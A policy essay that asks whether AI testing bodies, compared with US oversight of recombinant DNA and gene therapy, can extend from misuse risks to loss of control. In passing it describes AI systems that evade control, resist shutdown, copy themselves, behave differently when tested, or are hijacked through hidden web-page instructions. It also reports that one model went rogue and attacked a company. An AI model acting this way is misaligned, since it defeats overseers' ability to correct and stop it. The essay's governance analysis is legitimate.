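# Can oversight bodies created for near-term risks adapt to a new class of catastrophic risk?

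## Oversight bodies, their remits and the kinds of risk they face

An oversight body is a committee, institute or agency that reviews the risks of a technology and advises on, approves or restricts its use. Governments tend to create one when a particular danger worries people, and they fit its remit (the activities and risks it has to oversee) to that danger, but the technology and its risks later change. In 1974 biologists feared that a genetically altered bacterium might escape from a laboratory. Doctors later used the same techniques on patients, and governments began to fear that someone would use them to start a pandemic. AI is going through a similar change in far less time. The first government bodies for testing AI models date from 2023, and they have concentrated on whether a model could help someone break into a network or make a biological weapon. It is not yet known whether such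 bodies could also oversee AI systems that escape human control, but the older cases offer some evidence.

### What these bodies do and where their power comes from

Many oversight bodies only advise, as the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) did for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) on genetic engineering from 1974 to 2019. Others decide whether work may start. Under NIH's rules, no gene therapy trial may begin until a local biosafety committee has approved it. The bodies that governments have set up for AI, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, mainly run tests and leave others to act on the results. A few bodies, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), can forbid an activity, for example by halting a clinical trial or keeping a medicine off the market.

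The FDA can do this because Congress gave it the power by statute, and the statute binds companies whether or not they take public money. NIH has no comparable power over laboratories, but it attaches conditions to the research money it gives out. Its current guidelines (NIH, 2024) require any institution that takes NIH money for recombinant DNA work to follow them in all such work, whoever pays for the individual project. An institution that breaks them can lose its funding or have to ask NIH's permission for every project. A company that takes no NIH money has no duty to follow them.

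Officials know about this gap. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for the most dangerous experiments on pathogens, but its first footnote states that stopping all such work in the country would require another law.

The AI bodies mostly rely on the developer's consent, which is a weaker basis still. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISSI, describes it in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* as industry's main point of contact in government, responsible for making voluntary agreements and helping companies write voluntary standards. In May 2026, when the centre was still called CAISI, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to evaluations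 of their models before release. Such agreements can start quickly, without legislation, but they last only as long as both sides want them.

### Recombinant DNA and dual-use research

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces of genetic material, and it can copy itself inside a living cell. A biologist cuts a gene out of one organism, splices it into a plasmid (a small ring of DNA) and puts the plasmid into a bacterium, which copies the gene each time it divides. Manufacturers make human insulin this way. Concern about the technique's safety began with an experiment that the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned in the early 1970s. He meant to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked him what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and he did not carry out the last step. The Institute of Medicine's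 *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014) recounts that a National Academy of Sciences committee then asked scientists worldwide to postpone two types of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself.

Dual-use research serves legitimate purposes but could also cause serious harm. Gain-of-function research, in which scientists give an organism new or stronger properties, is the example that has given governments the most trouble. If a team found out which mutations would let a bird flu virus pass easily between people, vaccine makers could use the finding to know what to look out for, but others could use it to make the virus. The 2026 policy lists seven outcomes that can make an experiment of this kind dangerous, including a pathogen that spreads more readily, infects new hosts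 or overcomes a vaccine, and the re-creation of an extinct pathogen.

Locks and air filters cannot stop published findings from spreading, so the policy directs researchers to consider "informational" risks alongside biological ones and lists early disclosure to journals as a possible safeguard. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares the oversight of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and finds that information is much harder to govern than physical things. Successful regimes tend to focus on materials and equipment.

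### More of the same, a new use, a new class of risk

The mildest change an oversight body can face is growth in the activity it already oversees. If more laboratories splice more genes, the danger is still that something escapes, so the body needs more staff and a way to sort experiments by risk. The NIH Guidelines send the most serious experiments to the NIH director, leave many others to local committees and exempt the least risky, so the institutions doing the research handle most of any increase.

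A new use of the same technology can require more of an oversight body. When doctors began to put recombinant DNA into patients to try to cure inherited disease, the person in danger was the patient rather than a technician or a neighbour of the laboratory. Reviewers had to ask whether animal studies justified a trial, whether the patient or a sick child's parents understood the risk, and whether patients might pass genetic changes on to their children. Much of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee's (RAC's) knowledge still applied, but the committee lacked some of the information it needed. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a rare metabolic disorder, died in a gene therapy trial whose protocol the RAC had approved. According to the Institute of Medicine, the committee had not known that parts of the study broke the rules.

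The largest change is a new class of risk. In this report, a class of risk is a group of dangers that share a cause and call for the same expertise and tools. Someone who builds a pathogen to start a pandemic may use exactly the same methods as a careful biologist, but the cause of the danger is now a person's intention, which a biosafety committee is poorly equipped to judge. The committee's basic tool is a scale of four risk groups, which ranks pathogens by how ill they make a healthy adult and whether a treatment exists. The scale helps the committee choose the right laboratory, but not decide whom to trust inside it or which findings to leave unpublished. Those decisions are matters for security services and public health agencies as much as for microbiologists.

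The boundary between familiar and new risks is not entirely sharp. If a virus that scientists have made more contagious leaks by accident, the cause is familiar, but the result could be as bad as an attack. Scale alone therefore does not make a new class of risk, although it can make weaknesses in an existing oversight body unacceptable when they were tolerable before.

AI shows much the same pattern. Its testing bodies began with malicious use, and help with cyberattacks is the standard case. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide, reports that AI systems can find weaknesses in software and write malicious code, and that criminals and state-linked groups already use them. Testers can study this danger by giving one group of people the AI system, withholding it from another,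 and comparing how far each gets with a task. Each stronger model, and each new company that builds one, adds more work of this kind.

A new use of AI is the workplace agent, a system that acts on its own over many steps, perhaps with access to an employer's email, code or accounts. An agent can do damage even if nobody involved has bad intentions. Bengio and colleagues explain that an agent's mistake can take effect before anyone can step in, and that one agent can pass its error on to others. Outsiders can also hijack an agent by hiding instructions in a web page it reads. A tester has to examine the whole arrangement, including the permissions, the other software and the person meant to be watching, as well as the model.

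Loss of control is a new class of risk in which an AI system acts against its overseers' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for it: the system must be capable of undermining control, it must tend to use its capabilities to do so, and people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity. Tests for malicious use have no real counterpart to the second condition, because the tester supplies the bad intention and measures how far the model can help. The tendency is also hard to observe, because models, unlike viruses, can behave differently when tested, and they have become better at telling a test from real use.

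Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others think that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch them in time. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems at the time could not cause loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, took the same view of existing capabilities, but pointed to a growing number of experiments on systems that copy themselves or resist shutdown. It still described assessing this risk as more prediction than empirical science. Its definition is also broader, since it includes cases in which people passively hand over control, which no test of a single model would reveal.

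The classes of risk overlap here too. The same document lists cyberattack skills among the abilities that a system might use to escape control, so a body that measures those skills already has part of the evidence about that risk.

### What can happen to a remit

A government that notices such a change can extend the existing body's remit to cover the new use or class of risk. NIH is attempting this now. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) sets out a draft policy to replace its guidelines on recombinant and synthetic genetic material with rules for all biohazards, including natural pathogens, toxins and prions (misfolded proteins that cause brain disease). The policy would cover much more subject matter, but NIH's power would still come from the conditions it attaches to its funding.

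In a handover, part of one body's remit passes to another. The existing guidelines allow this on a small scale. An experiment can go ahead without NIH's review if another federal agency with authority over the experiment has cleared it.

A body can also lose part of its remit. In April 2019 NIH ended the RAC's review of individual gene therapy trials and stopped requiring that they be reported to NIH as well as the FDA. The FDA gained no new task, because it was already reviewing those trials.

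The remaining outcome is replacement, in which a new body takes over the field. The 2026 policy on pathogens moves toward this by ordering the federal agencies that fund research to set up a single independent body to review any project that might become dangerous gain-of-function work.

Sometimes nobody decides which body is responsible for a danger, and it falls between remits. The 2026 policy's ban does not cover most purely computational biology, even when researchers use software to design new forms of biological agents. The policy provides an interagency group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

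### When an extension is credible

Extending an existing body's remit to a new risk is credible only if the body has the legal reach, expertise, measuring tools, independence and speed that the risk requires. Extension looks cheap because the offices and staff are already there.

Legal reach means authority over the people who could cause the harm. Funding conditions give an oversight body this authority over university laboratories that take grants, but not over private firms or terrorist groups that don't.

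Expertise is probably the easiest of the five to add. NIH at first restricted the RAC to specialists in recombinant DNA, then brought in other scientists and members from outside science, beginning with a professor of government and a professor of ethics. Measuring tools are harder to add because a body cannot buy a test that no one has invented. For AI, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results from before a model's release do not reliably predict what it will do afterwards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on how badly a model could behave, so a clean result is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

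An oversight body needs independence from the people it oversees, which is why NIH's draft bars committee members from judging their own projects. It also needs independence from politicians. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried a report in November that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A centre in that position may find it harder to publish unwelcome results.

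How quickly oversight bodies need to adapt depends on how fast the risk changes. NIH is now proposing to replace rules that go back nearly 50 years, and that pace has been more or less tolerable in biology. For AI, the Singapore document suggests that better tests of dangerous capabilities may be critical within several months. But governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting for proof may leave people exposed.

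An oversight body's strength in one area, such as expertise, does not make up for weakness in another, such as authority. Private laboratories can ignore good advice from a committee of excellent virologists that has no authority over them. A new body has to meet the same demands, and it starts with only the legal powers, money and staff that its founders secure.

There are roughly three views on what governments should do. The first is that they should extend existing bodies, because staff, access and working relationships take years to build. The second is that each new class of risk needs its own body. Vermeer records one such proposal, by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, for an international AI body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The third is that a body should keep a narrow remit and close when its work is done. Supporters of this view can cite NIH's own argument in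 2018 for ending duplicate reviews of gene therapy.

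## The case for extending the bodies that already exist

People who want governments to extend existing oversight bodies usually begin by arguing that a new one takes a long time to build. It has to hire specialists, find secure premises, develop tests and persuade companies or laboratories to give it access. An existing body has already done all of this when a new risk appears.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a mid-2025 memo, applies this argument to the US government's AI testing centre, then called CAISI, and proposes a much larger centre with 80 to 150 technical staff. The slowest part to build is a computing facility. Some tests need a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model, so a government centre that holds them becomes a target for foreign intelligence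 services. The memo therefore asks for a core facility with no connection to outside networks. This facility might need only 128 to 512 advanced processors, compared with 200,000 in one cluster owned by the AI company xAI, but it would have to withstand attack by a hostile state. On the memo's schedule, construction begins after about a year and the centre reaches full strength after eighteen months at the earliest. That would be quick in biology, but AI companies can release several models in the same time.

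The Federation of American Scientists' later paper *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) applies the same reasoning to older institutions. An executive order of June 2026 told security agencies to build classified tests of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The paper proposes bringing in outside assessors from research centres that the federal government already funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Extra assessment takes time and money, but these centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. They also receive no money from the developers whose models they would assess.

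### The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee as a model

In 2014, a committee of the Institute of Medicine reviewed the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC). The reviewers thought gene therapy had become familiar enough for the RAC to stop examining most individual trials, but they wanted its other work to continue. In Recommendation 4-2, they asked the NIH director to set up a working group to consider whether other emerging technologies needed extra oversight, and whether one body should cover them together with gene therapy. If the technologies did need it, the RAC should serve as "one possible model". The reviewers were thinking of fields such as regenerative medicine, which uses living cells and tissues, and nanomedicine, whose tiny particles can cross cell membranes and reach unexpected parts of the body.

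The reviewers wanted to keep several of the RAC's functions. The RAC discussed research in public, which let investigators share their findings and let other people raise objections. The reviewers credited this openness with much of the public's trust in gene therapy. The RAC also collected reports of harm from many trials. A bad reaction to a new way of delivering genes can look isolated to the doctor running one trial, and the pattern appears only when someone compares several trials. Local review boards often had no specialist in a new technique, so the reviewers wanted a national body to advise and teach them. They also wanted it to examine individual trials that raised exceptional problems.

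Gostin, Altevogt and Pope (2014), in *Future Oversight of Recombinant DNA Research*, an article about the committee's advice, added that gene therapy was no longer necessarily the technology that most deserved extra attention. On this view, a government should move its scarce reviewers to wherever the uncertainty is greatest. But the three thought other arrangements would be as viable as the RAC, such as a central ethics board with specialists in each field. The Institute of Medicine likewise suggested either an Emerging Technologies Advisory Committee that would work much like the RAC or a pool of experts whom NIH could call on when needed.

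Recommendation 4-2 is good evidence that informed people thought a body like the RAC could take on new technologies. It is weaker evidence about a new class of risk, because it covered only treatments that had reached human trials, where the main danger was still to the patient. The recommendation gives little reason to think that the RAC could have judged whether someone might use a technique as a weapon.

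When NIH proposed to end the RAC's reviews of individual trials, PRIMR, an association for people who oversee research, objected that the committee's independence, expertise and openness made it uniquely able to deal with the newest genetic technologies. PRIMR considered the RAC's original role at least as essential as it had been 45 years earlier.

### Rules that are easy to change

Extension also has to be quick. The Institute of Medicine records that some health department officials in the 1970s wanted to issue the NIH Guidelines as formal regulations, but did not get their way. Nelson Wivel, who once directed the NIH office that supported the RAC, argued that the guidelines' lack of statutory force had helped, because NIH could easily amend them as the science changed without waiting for Congress to rewrite a law. NIH used this freedom after the 2014 review. *How Gene Therapy Research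 Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight* reports that NIH revised the guidelines in 2016 so that local boards would decide which trials needed the RAC's attention.

Kahn (2009), in *Who's Afraid of the RAC?*, drew a similar lesson while serving on the committee. He argued that nobody can predict where research will go, so "oversight policy and practice must evolve with the science". He also thought that the RAC worked well beside the FDA, because the FDA could hold people to account and the RAC could discuss their work openly. The two bodies overlapped and sometimes hindered each other, but he considered public trust worth these drawbacks.

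If rules are easy to amend, an agency can cut them as easily as it can extend them. PRIMR complained that NIH's proposal removed all mention of the RAC's membership, duties and openness from the guidelines. The reach of such rules also depends on federal funding. Kahn gives the example of President George W. Bush's 2001 decision to limit federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which also reduced the share of that research that federal agencies could oversee.

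Wivel's argument is harder to apply to AI because the leading developers do not depend on federal research grants. The nearest equivalent may be government purchasing. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the company's plan for federal AI law, would bar federal agencies from using advanced AI systems that have not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. An agency could probably revise such a condition fairly quickly, but the condition would affect only developers that want to sell to the government.

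### Support from people who doubt the distant risk

A body can keep its staff and laboratories from one risk to the next only if its funding continues. Supporters of extension expect concern about near-term risks to sustain that funding, because people who doubt that AI will ever escape human control may still want protection against hackers.

This idea has a history in writing about AI. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, described a field divided into "presentists" and "futurists" and proposed to reconcile them. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the division a mistake. They argued that people worried about very advanced AI had reason to care about policies and working relationships formed now, because these could greatly affect what happens later, and that people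 concerned with present harms, such as biased algorithms, could learn from the other group's forecasts and contingency plans.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, went further and found that people used the distinction between near- and long-term to mix up four things: how advanced the AI is, how far in the future its effects lie, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Each is a matter of degree and can vary separately from the others. For example, a test of whether an existing model could help someone make a biological weapon involves present-day AI but an extreme and quite uncertain harm. A body that runs such tests already has practice in judging rare catastrophes from little evidence, which it would also need for loss of control. Prunkl and Whittlestone were writing about research priorities, so applying their argument to oversight bodies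 is an inference.

The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He argued that nobody could work productively on a problem so remote. An existing testing body partly addresses this objection, since its staff can learn from real models while they prepare for later ones.

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) explains how people with such different views might act together. It borrows from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same practical measure for different reasons without settling their deeper dispute. This approach suits urgent problems when the dispute will not end soon. For example, two people could back the same rule asking AI researchers to be more careful about what they publish, one because criminals could exploit the research and the other because she fears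 what open development of advanced AI would lead to.

Stix and Maas argue from history that experts have more influence on governments when they are united. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and, in Stix and Maas's view, missed a chance to shape policy. These examples make the idea plausible, but a few selected cases cannot show how often such alliances last.

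Recent American politics offers some support. The Federation of American Scientists observed in a 2025 memo that even people sceptical of particular AI risks often favour better tests. In June 2026 the US House science committee voted unanimously to give CAISI a basis in law (Roll Call, 2026). The next month OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, called this a loss of control and said it underscored the urgency of CAISI's mission, FedScoop reported. He cited an example of the newer risk to argue for a centre that had mostly tested for misuse.

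### What the argument depends on

OpenAI's plan is the fullest recent proposal for extending CAISI. It would make the centre permanent and build up its expertise and credibility. The centre would then "take on new responsibilities as emerging risks and governance needs become clearer", with staff, money and legal powers to match each one. Once it was ready, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before public release. Companies would have to assess their models for loss of control as well as for help with cyberattacks and weapons. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), by OpenAI's head of global affairs, described CAISI as a source of "durable federal capacity".

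The general case for extension can be set out as four premises:

1. A new class of risk can become serious before a government has time to build a competent body from nothing.
2. Work on today's risk pays for staff, facilities, tests and access that a government would not buy for a risk many people doubt.
3. Skill at dealing with today's risk transfers to the next one.
4. The government can widen the body's remit and powers in time, and its supporters will still back it when it does.

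If all four hold, extending an existing body gives earlier and better oversight than a new body could. The argument depends most on the transfer of skill. If skills do not transfer, the government has a well-funded body with loyal supporters and the wrong tests, and the public may take comfort from results that provide little information about the new danger.

Some of a testing body's resources would clearly carry over to a new class of risk. A secure computer that can hold a model's weights for a test of biological knowledge can also hold them for a test of deception. Access agreements carry over if their terms are broad enough. Some of the staff may already have the right background. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted in July 2026 that CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI.

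Testing methods are the doubtful part of the case for extending existing bodies. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line commentary written for the Institute for Security and Technology on OpenAI's plan, Khan (2026) notes that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control. The same is true of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and which OpenAI wants CAISI to treat as urgent. The Federation of American Scientists' memo would have one evaluation programme test both for dangerous capabilities and for goals such as seeking power, but it assumes, without showing, that one programme would have the skills for both.

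Supporters of extension can reasonably answer that a new body would not have these tests either, and would also lack people who had spent years designing tests and trying them on real models. Extension therefore looks better than starting again, although the extended body may still not be good enough. The functions that the Institute of Medicine wanted to preserve also support extension, because they were mostly ways of working, such as meeting in public and comparing reports of harm, and needed little knowledge specific to genetics. An AI body could likewise apply its experience of collecting incident reports to a new risk well before it had a reliable test.

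### When the larger remit starts to cost something

A common objection is that people who agree on a small remit may disagree about a larger one. A company may be happy to lend a model to government testers for a few weeks, but oversight of loss of control could require it to let assessors examine models it uses only internally, and perhaps to delay a release. Stix and Maas accept that the kind of agreement they propose may be brittle, because the parties have never discussed where it ends and a new question can make it break down suddenly.

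So far, support for testing AI has grown as the risks have become more visible. In June 2026, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive wanted lawmakers to pay for testing at the Commerce Department and reject any system of pre-release government approval. In September, after the attack on Hugging Face, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company wanted binding rules on testing, independent assessment and incident reporting. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* also covered its support for compulsory third-party reviews.

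There is much less agreement on whether a government body may stop a release. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a model, and a company could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. Khan notes that the rule would therefore bind companies only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. Anthropic, another leading developer, published a plan eight days later under which the government could block or reverse a deployment. Both companies favour government testing, but they disagree on whether the government should be able to block a model, the power that might matter most if a test showed that the model was likely to escape control.

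Stix and Maas's remedy is to agree on specific measures, such as a certification scheme with named tests, instead of vague principles. Congress could similarly specify which new risks would widen CAISI's remit and what access and powers would come with them. This would expose disagreements early, but it would also lose some supporters at the start and give up part of the flexibility that Wivel valued. Khan argues that some loss of flexibility is healthy, because a body that can freely rewrite its own standards is always open to influence from the companies that know most about the technology.

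Congress has not yet had to decide how much funding CAISI should get. The bill that the House committee approved unanimously would authorise $20 million a year, less than a third of the lowest annual budget in the Federation of American Scientists' memo. According to Transformer, some members tried to raise the amount, but a procedural ceiling on spending kept them from formally introducing their amendments.

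## The case for a new body for each new class of risk

Those who want a new body for each new class of risk think that larger budgets often do little good because the money goes to people whose skills suit a different danger. A body's founders decide what counts as harm, which experts will sit on it, whom it answers to and which methods it will accept. These choices then reinforce one another. Specialists in one danger get better at measuring it, officials and companies come to expect that kind of result, and the body fills its next vacancy with someone who can produce more of it.

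The fear of an escaped organism determined all of these things for the RAC. Its first members were specialists in recombinant DNA, it advised an agency that mainly funds research, and it relied on laboratory containment. These choices were much better suited to guarding against accidents than against misuse.

The National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) describes a later case. US policies of 2012 and 2014 on dual-use research applied to a fixed list of pathogens and toxins and to seven kinds of experiment, and universities used these lists to decide what to review. Biologists are now trying to build synthetic cells, some of which fall between a chemical mixture and a living organism. Such a cell might be dangerous but contain nothing on the lists.

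### How institutions change

Political scientists call this pattern path dependence: the choices open to people now depend on choices made earlier. Rixen and Viola define it roughly this way in *Uses and Abuses of the Concept of Path Dependence* and complain that many writers use the term much more vaguely. A clear example is Social Security, the American public pension system, which Hacker (2004) discusses at length in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*. Pensioners organise to protect their payments and workers plan their lives around them, so a government that now wants a different system finds it very hard to switch. An oversight body can create similar attachments on a smaller scale, through its laboratories, its employees' careers and the companies that have built procedures around its tests.

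Path-dependent institutions still change, often gradually. *Beyond Continuity* (Streeck and Thelen, 2005) lists the ways this happens, of which layering, drift and conversion matter most here.

In layering, lawmakers add new rules on top of or beside old ones, often because they cannot remove the old ones. Hacker's example is the tax relief that Congress introduced for private retirement accounts while leaving Social Security in place. In biology, NIH amended its guidelines in 2013 to cover synthetic genetic material as well as recombinant DNA, but kept the existing containment system.

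Drift occurs when rules stay the same but changing circumstances alter their effect. In 1974 Congress passed a law on workplace benefits with a little-noticed clause that exempted health plans financed directly by employers from state regulation. Companies rushed to set up such plans, and the exemption increasingly frustrated states trying to reduce the number of people without insurance. Hacker stresses that drift is often deliberate. To keep their exemption, employers only had to stop Congress from revising the law. The NIH Guidelines drifted too, because private companies paid for more of the research on recombinant DNA and rules tied to NIH money covered a smaller share of it.

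Drift is probably the most worrying of these processes for an oversight body because it is so easy to bring about. An AI company that dislikes scrutiny of loss-of-control risks can praise the existing testing centre and lobby against any change to its remit, without having to oppose government testing.

Conversion means putting existing rules to a new purpose without rewriting them. Mahoney and Thelen, in *Explaining Institutional Change*, mention the YMCA, which new leaders changed from a mainly religious organisation into a broader community one. They also describe the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which Congress created in 1964 and made weak so that the law would pass. The commission's officials worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court, the courts read the law broadly, and the United States developed one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world.

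The commission's history suggests that founders don't settle a body's future, and Mahoney and Thelen add that important research finds real lock-in to be rare. But the commission had a statute that courts could interpret broadly, and allies who wanted them to do so. The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre works mainly through voluntary agreements, and no court can interpret those to bind a company that wants to leave.

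The theory is also better at describing change than at explaining it, an objection that Béland and Powell discuss. When a body's rules leave its officials little discretion and opponents can easily block reform, Hacker's scheme predicts drift, while Mahoney and Thelen's version of it predicts layering. Political science therefore gives good reasons to expect trouble when a government extends an old body, but it cannot predict which bodies will fail to adapt.

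### What the Asilomar conference left out

In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to end a pause on recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed that research could resume if scientists matched containment to the estimated danger. They recommended four levels of precaution, and riskier work would use bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Some experiments, such as cloning the genes for toxins, would not go ahead. NIH drew on these recommendations for its 1976 guidelines.

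Critics object that the Asilomar conference set aside intentional misuse. The National Academies, citing the scholars Susan Wright and Benjamin Hurlbut, report that discussions around the conference deliberately separated misuse from accidental release. American policy therefore first treated genetic engineering as a containment problem, which biologists could largely handle themselves.

According to the Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies*, Congress was preparing strict rules in case the biologists at Asilomar failed to agree, and many participants wanted to avoid them. One participant thought the agreed guidelines were "probably the fastest route towards the science we know".

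Social questions came up anyway in the summer of 1976, when people packed a hearing on recombinant DNA in Cambridge, Massachusetts. One protest sign read "No recombination without representation!" Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI*, an article about the historian Luis Campos, recounts that the hearing led to a citizen-led review board, which spent months writing guidelines for research. A scale of laboratory precautions could not give the protesters the say they wanted in the future of the technology, so Cambridge needed a new body with different members.

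Defenders of Asilomar reply that a narrow agenda made agreement possible. The participants had only four days, and they disagreed sharply even about containment, which many of them understood well. If they had also had to settle biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, they might have agreed on nothing. Two of the organisers, Paul Berg and Maxine Singer, argued in 1995 that the consensus had spared scientists restrictive legislation and let them get on with valuable research. Weapons also had their own forum, because the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans their development, came into force in 1975, the year of the conference.

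This defends the conference better than it defends the decades that followed. Leaving a question out does little harm if another body soon takes it up. But for almost 30 years, the best-known US committee on genetic engineering had no clear responsibility for misuse, one of the technology's gravest dangers. Misuse did not become a central concern of US biotechnology policy until the 1990s, and the government created a separate board for dual-use research, the NSABB, only after a 2004 report called attention to the problem.

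### Proposals for a new AI body

Government testing of AI also began with a narrow agenda, and some members of Congress want new bodies with their own legal powers to oversee more advanced systems. An early attempt was the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, which Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced in December 2024. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to oversee the most advanced models. FedScoop reported that the office would have had a Senate-confirmed head and written a "take-home test" for developers to check their systems for extreme risks. AGORA's database entry on the bill adds that it would have set security standards and prohibited the deployment of risky models. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

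The sponsors' announcement, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, defined those risks as chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats, and did not include loss of control. If the bill had passed, the United States would have gained a new statutory office focused on much the same risks as its existing testing centre. A new body avoids the assumptions of an older one only if its founders have noticed the new risk.

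The next major bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, did name loss of control. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it that September. It would apply to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a testing programme, and every developer of such a model would have to take part and hand over its code, training data and weights on request. A developer that refused could not release the model and would pay a fine of at least $1 million a day.

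These powers are narrower than they look. Developers must take part in the tests, but their models do not have to pass. The ban on deployment covers only release outside the company, although a system could also escape control while its developer was using it internally. The bill defines loss of control so broadly that it includes a system that breaks its operators' rules or works outside its intended scope, even if someone can switch it off at once. A programme using this definition would collect many ordinary malfunctions along with the few events that mattered most.

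Hawley and Blumenthal left the permanent arrangement open. Within 360 days the Energy Department would have to recommend one to Congress, possibly a new agency, and then update its recommendation every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. These provisions offer some protection against path dependence because they force lawmakers to revisit the design. The trigger is harder to change, because the department could propose a new definition of an advanced system but Congress would have to pass another law to approve it. Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a page that tracks the bill, lists its referral to a Senate committee on the day it was introduced as the latest action.

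In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much more ambitious plan, with a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Their summary of the proposal, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies the ban to systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and to systems able to plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity". The department would monitor advanced systems throughout their lifecycles and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to resist a shutdown command. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

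Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that companies would also have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and obtain approval before releasing it. The bill would ban systems with "precursor" characteristics as well, including the ability to deceive people or modify their own functions. The new department would therefore need reliable ways to measure deception and self-modification almost from its first day. Because its decisions would carry heavy penalties, a false alarm would do harm that one from a purely advisory centre would not.

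The bill had no number when Roll Call covered it on 23 September. Cappelletti (2026), in the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed it. A rival bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would instead extend the work of an existing body, NIST, by having it write voluntary guidelines for the safe use of AI agents, according to Common Dreams.

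Proposals for an international agency are less developed. Sam Altman earlier suggested a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the idea still has supporters. AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reported a similar appeal in September. A week later Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, addressed the UN Security Council. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported that Amodei asked for common standards on testing, misuse and loss of control, and that Britain planned to put the subject at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027. These requests were for rules, and they included no agreed trigger or inspection powers for an agency to use. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any "new global governance structure", and an agency without the United States would have no authority over several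 of the leading developers.

### Starting without staff, access or trust

The main difficulty with a new body is the slow start that supporters of extending existing bodies warn about. If the danger is close, the new body may have to learn its job when there is least time.

Hawley and Blumenthal would put the new programme inside the Energy Department, which already exists. According to another bill, the *Department of Energy AI Act*, the department's 17 national laboratories have more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers. The Office of Senator Luján's *TEST AI Act One Pager* (2023) described the department as the only federal agency with the computing and data needed to build and test advanced AI. With such resources, 90 days might be enough to open an office and begin some tests, but it would not be enough to invent a dependable test of whether a model is hiding its aims.

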